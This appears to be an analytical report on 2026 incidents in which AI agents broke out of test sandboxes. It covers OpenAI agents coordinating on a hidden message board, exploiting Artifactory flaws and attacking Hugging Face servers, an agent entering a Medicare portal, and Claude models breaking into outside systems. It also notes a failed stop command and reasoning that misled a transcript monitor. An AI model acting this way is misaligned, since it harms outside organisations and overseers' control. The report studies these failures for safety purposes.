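OpenAI's test environment was harder to judge with one question. OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct internet connection. Its agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. They began leaving notes for each other there, found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and used those flaws to get online. They then attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to their test tasks. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

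Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the unauthorised message board. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents that drove most of the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent.

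These runs were also part of a capability assessment. The question "Does it have internet access?" would have got a truthful "no" if it meant a direct connection. The broader question "Can it reach anything that can reach the internet?" would have got a "yes" because of Artifactory, but it would also have got a "yes" for many harmless research jobs that installed software the same way.

OpenAI also had a kind of screen for deciding which work to monitor closely. In August, it said it had mainly monitored models its staff were using internally and the training of its frontier models, which it considered its highest-risk work. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and the cybersecurity tests seem not to have been among the work it monitored most closely.

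People noticed parts of the problem. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting online without permission. On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to one of the cybersecurity tests, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board out of folder names, and they soon got back online through another unknown flaw.

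The incident response leaders had not understood what the message board meant. They would probably not have learned this from a more detailed assessment of any one agent, because the danger came from many agents sharing what they found. Somebody needed to put the three warnings together to recognize that danger.

OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in a similar incident before the attack on Hugging Face, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune. OpenAI confirmed the takeover only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. Someone who reviewed only the published incidents before July would have missed it.

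### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was doing health research in June when it gained access to data on a Medicare portal, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) identifies the portal as the Medicare Statistics Portal and says that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

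The government revealed the breach only in September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra. A screening question about the task's purpose would have raised little concern, since many people use agents to look up health statistics. The answer to "Can it reach outside systems?" would have been yes, but a research agent that can't open websites is of little use. Requiring a person to approve any attempt to get past an access control would have been more practical, though the agent or its software would still have had to recognise that it was making such an attempt.

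### What one question would have flagged

Nobody applied these questions to the systems beforehand, so the answers below are judgements made in hindsight, when it is easy to pick the right question.

| Incident | Can it reach outside systems? | Can it act without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude break-ins | "No" on a form, "yes" after a check of every route | Yes |
| UK test of Mythos 5 | Yes, on purpose | Probably |
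| Attack on Hugging Face | "No" directly, "yes" through Artifactory | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Probably |

The cases at Meta and Google belong with the first or second row, because a model can't enter a real company's system without some route to it.

The question about approval would have flagged every incident, but it would also have flagged nearly every other agent, since acting without constant approval is what makes agents useful. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported after an initial scan that it had no evidence of agents hacking anyone during its own tests (METR, 2026). Yet any of its agents that acted without approval would have got the same "yes" as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

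Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have been able to reach the internet, and six of them involved a break-in. That is roughly 23,500 false alarms for each run with a break-in.

Anthropic later searched much more widely, in two stages. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (1.9%). Claude then reviewed those and found the seven known runs but no others as serious. Flagged transcripts were therefore about 50 times more likely to contain a break-in than transcripts chosen at random, but only about one in 1.3 million did. The search was practical because software did both stages.

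The first search missed the fourth incident because it left out some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these transcripts while preparing material for METR. If Anthropic had relied on the first search, the seventh run might have stayed unknown.

So many false alarms would make the question useless if every "yes" led to a $200,000 assessment, but often the right response to "it can reach the internet" is to close the connection. If that takes $1,000 of an engineer's time, it is worth doing even when the probability of harm is 200 times lower than would justify the full assessment, provided it prevents the same share of the loss. One check can also cover many runs. All four Claude incidents happened in environments from the same partner, so testers could have checked each environment once instead of examining thousands of runs.

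Quick questions about permissions would also have helped. Anthropic didn't specify in its prompts which systems the models could attack, and the company thinks a clear statement would probably have kept the models off the internet. Asking "does the stop command work?" would have exposed the fault that kept Opus 4.6 going. Asking which actions can't be undone might have led testers to block publishing and deleting even where a model needed web access.

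### What needed a deeper look

Closing the connection would have prevented the damage, but testers would still have needed long, unusual tests to learn how the models would behave if another connection stayed open.

When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies identified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. A quick test of whether the model could tell real systems from simulated ones would therefore have been reassuring. During the run itself, however, the model clearly identified the systems as real in about 1% of its steps.

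The problem grew as the model kept working. Anthropic replayed parts of the run and added a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time three steps later. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a test of a few minutes could easily have missed this.

After the incident, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. At a rate of 82%, three runs would have had a 99% chance of showing the problem. It was therefore missed before release because nobody had thought of the right exercise, not because the sample was too small. These rates may overstate the danger, since the software that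 ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour. More generally, models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

A full assessment had produced a faint warning. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was real, but it was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, so the tests weren't precise enough to show that it mattered. Employees also found that version much easier to use, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the training was a mistake.

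Interactions between agents are even harder to reproduce. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, including a message board with notes from other agents, and none of its production models carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This is some evidence that the production models are safer, but a few prepared notes don't closely reproduce the interactions of 1,200 agents sharing discoveries for days.

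Misuse can also look harmless when each request is viewed on its own. Jackson and colleagues report that North Korean operatives with little coding ability have used AI to keep engineering jobs at Fortune 500 companies. Most of their requests are presumably for normal programming help, so neither a test of dangerous capabilities nor a question about the type of use would identify them. The danger depends on who is asking and why. Staff who look for patterns across many conversations have a better chance of noticing such misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. It covers only cases the investigators caught, so it can't show how many others went unnoticed.

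### What neither kind of assessment found

Neither a questionnaire nor a close study of the model would have revealed the unknown flaws in Artifactory. Security experts might have found them by attacking the test environment, but they would have been assessing OpenAI's computers rather than its model. When a failure depends on both a model and its environment, the people who assess the model and the people who secure the environment can each work carefully and still miss it.

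The victims of the Claude break-ins didn't catch what the assessments missed. When Anthropic contacted the first three organisations in July, it reached two, and neither had noticed anything. The January incident came to light only in August. A developer that relied on outside complaints would have concluded that its tests were safe.

Live monitoring might have stopped the incidents even though no assessment had predicted them. OpenAI found that an automated reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. In early experiments, giving the models the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use could also make them more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. OpenAI had left out these protections to measure the models' full abilities, and Anthropic had left out its own for the same reason, so the most thorough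 capability tests ran with the weakest safeguards.

Monitors can also miss failures. When Anthropic ran several on the records of its incidents, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning had led that monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about half of them.
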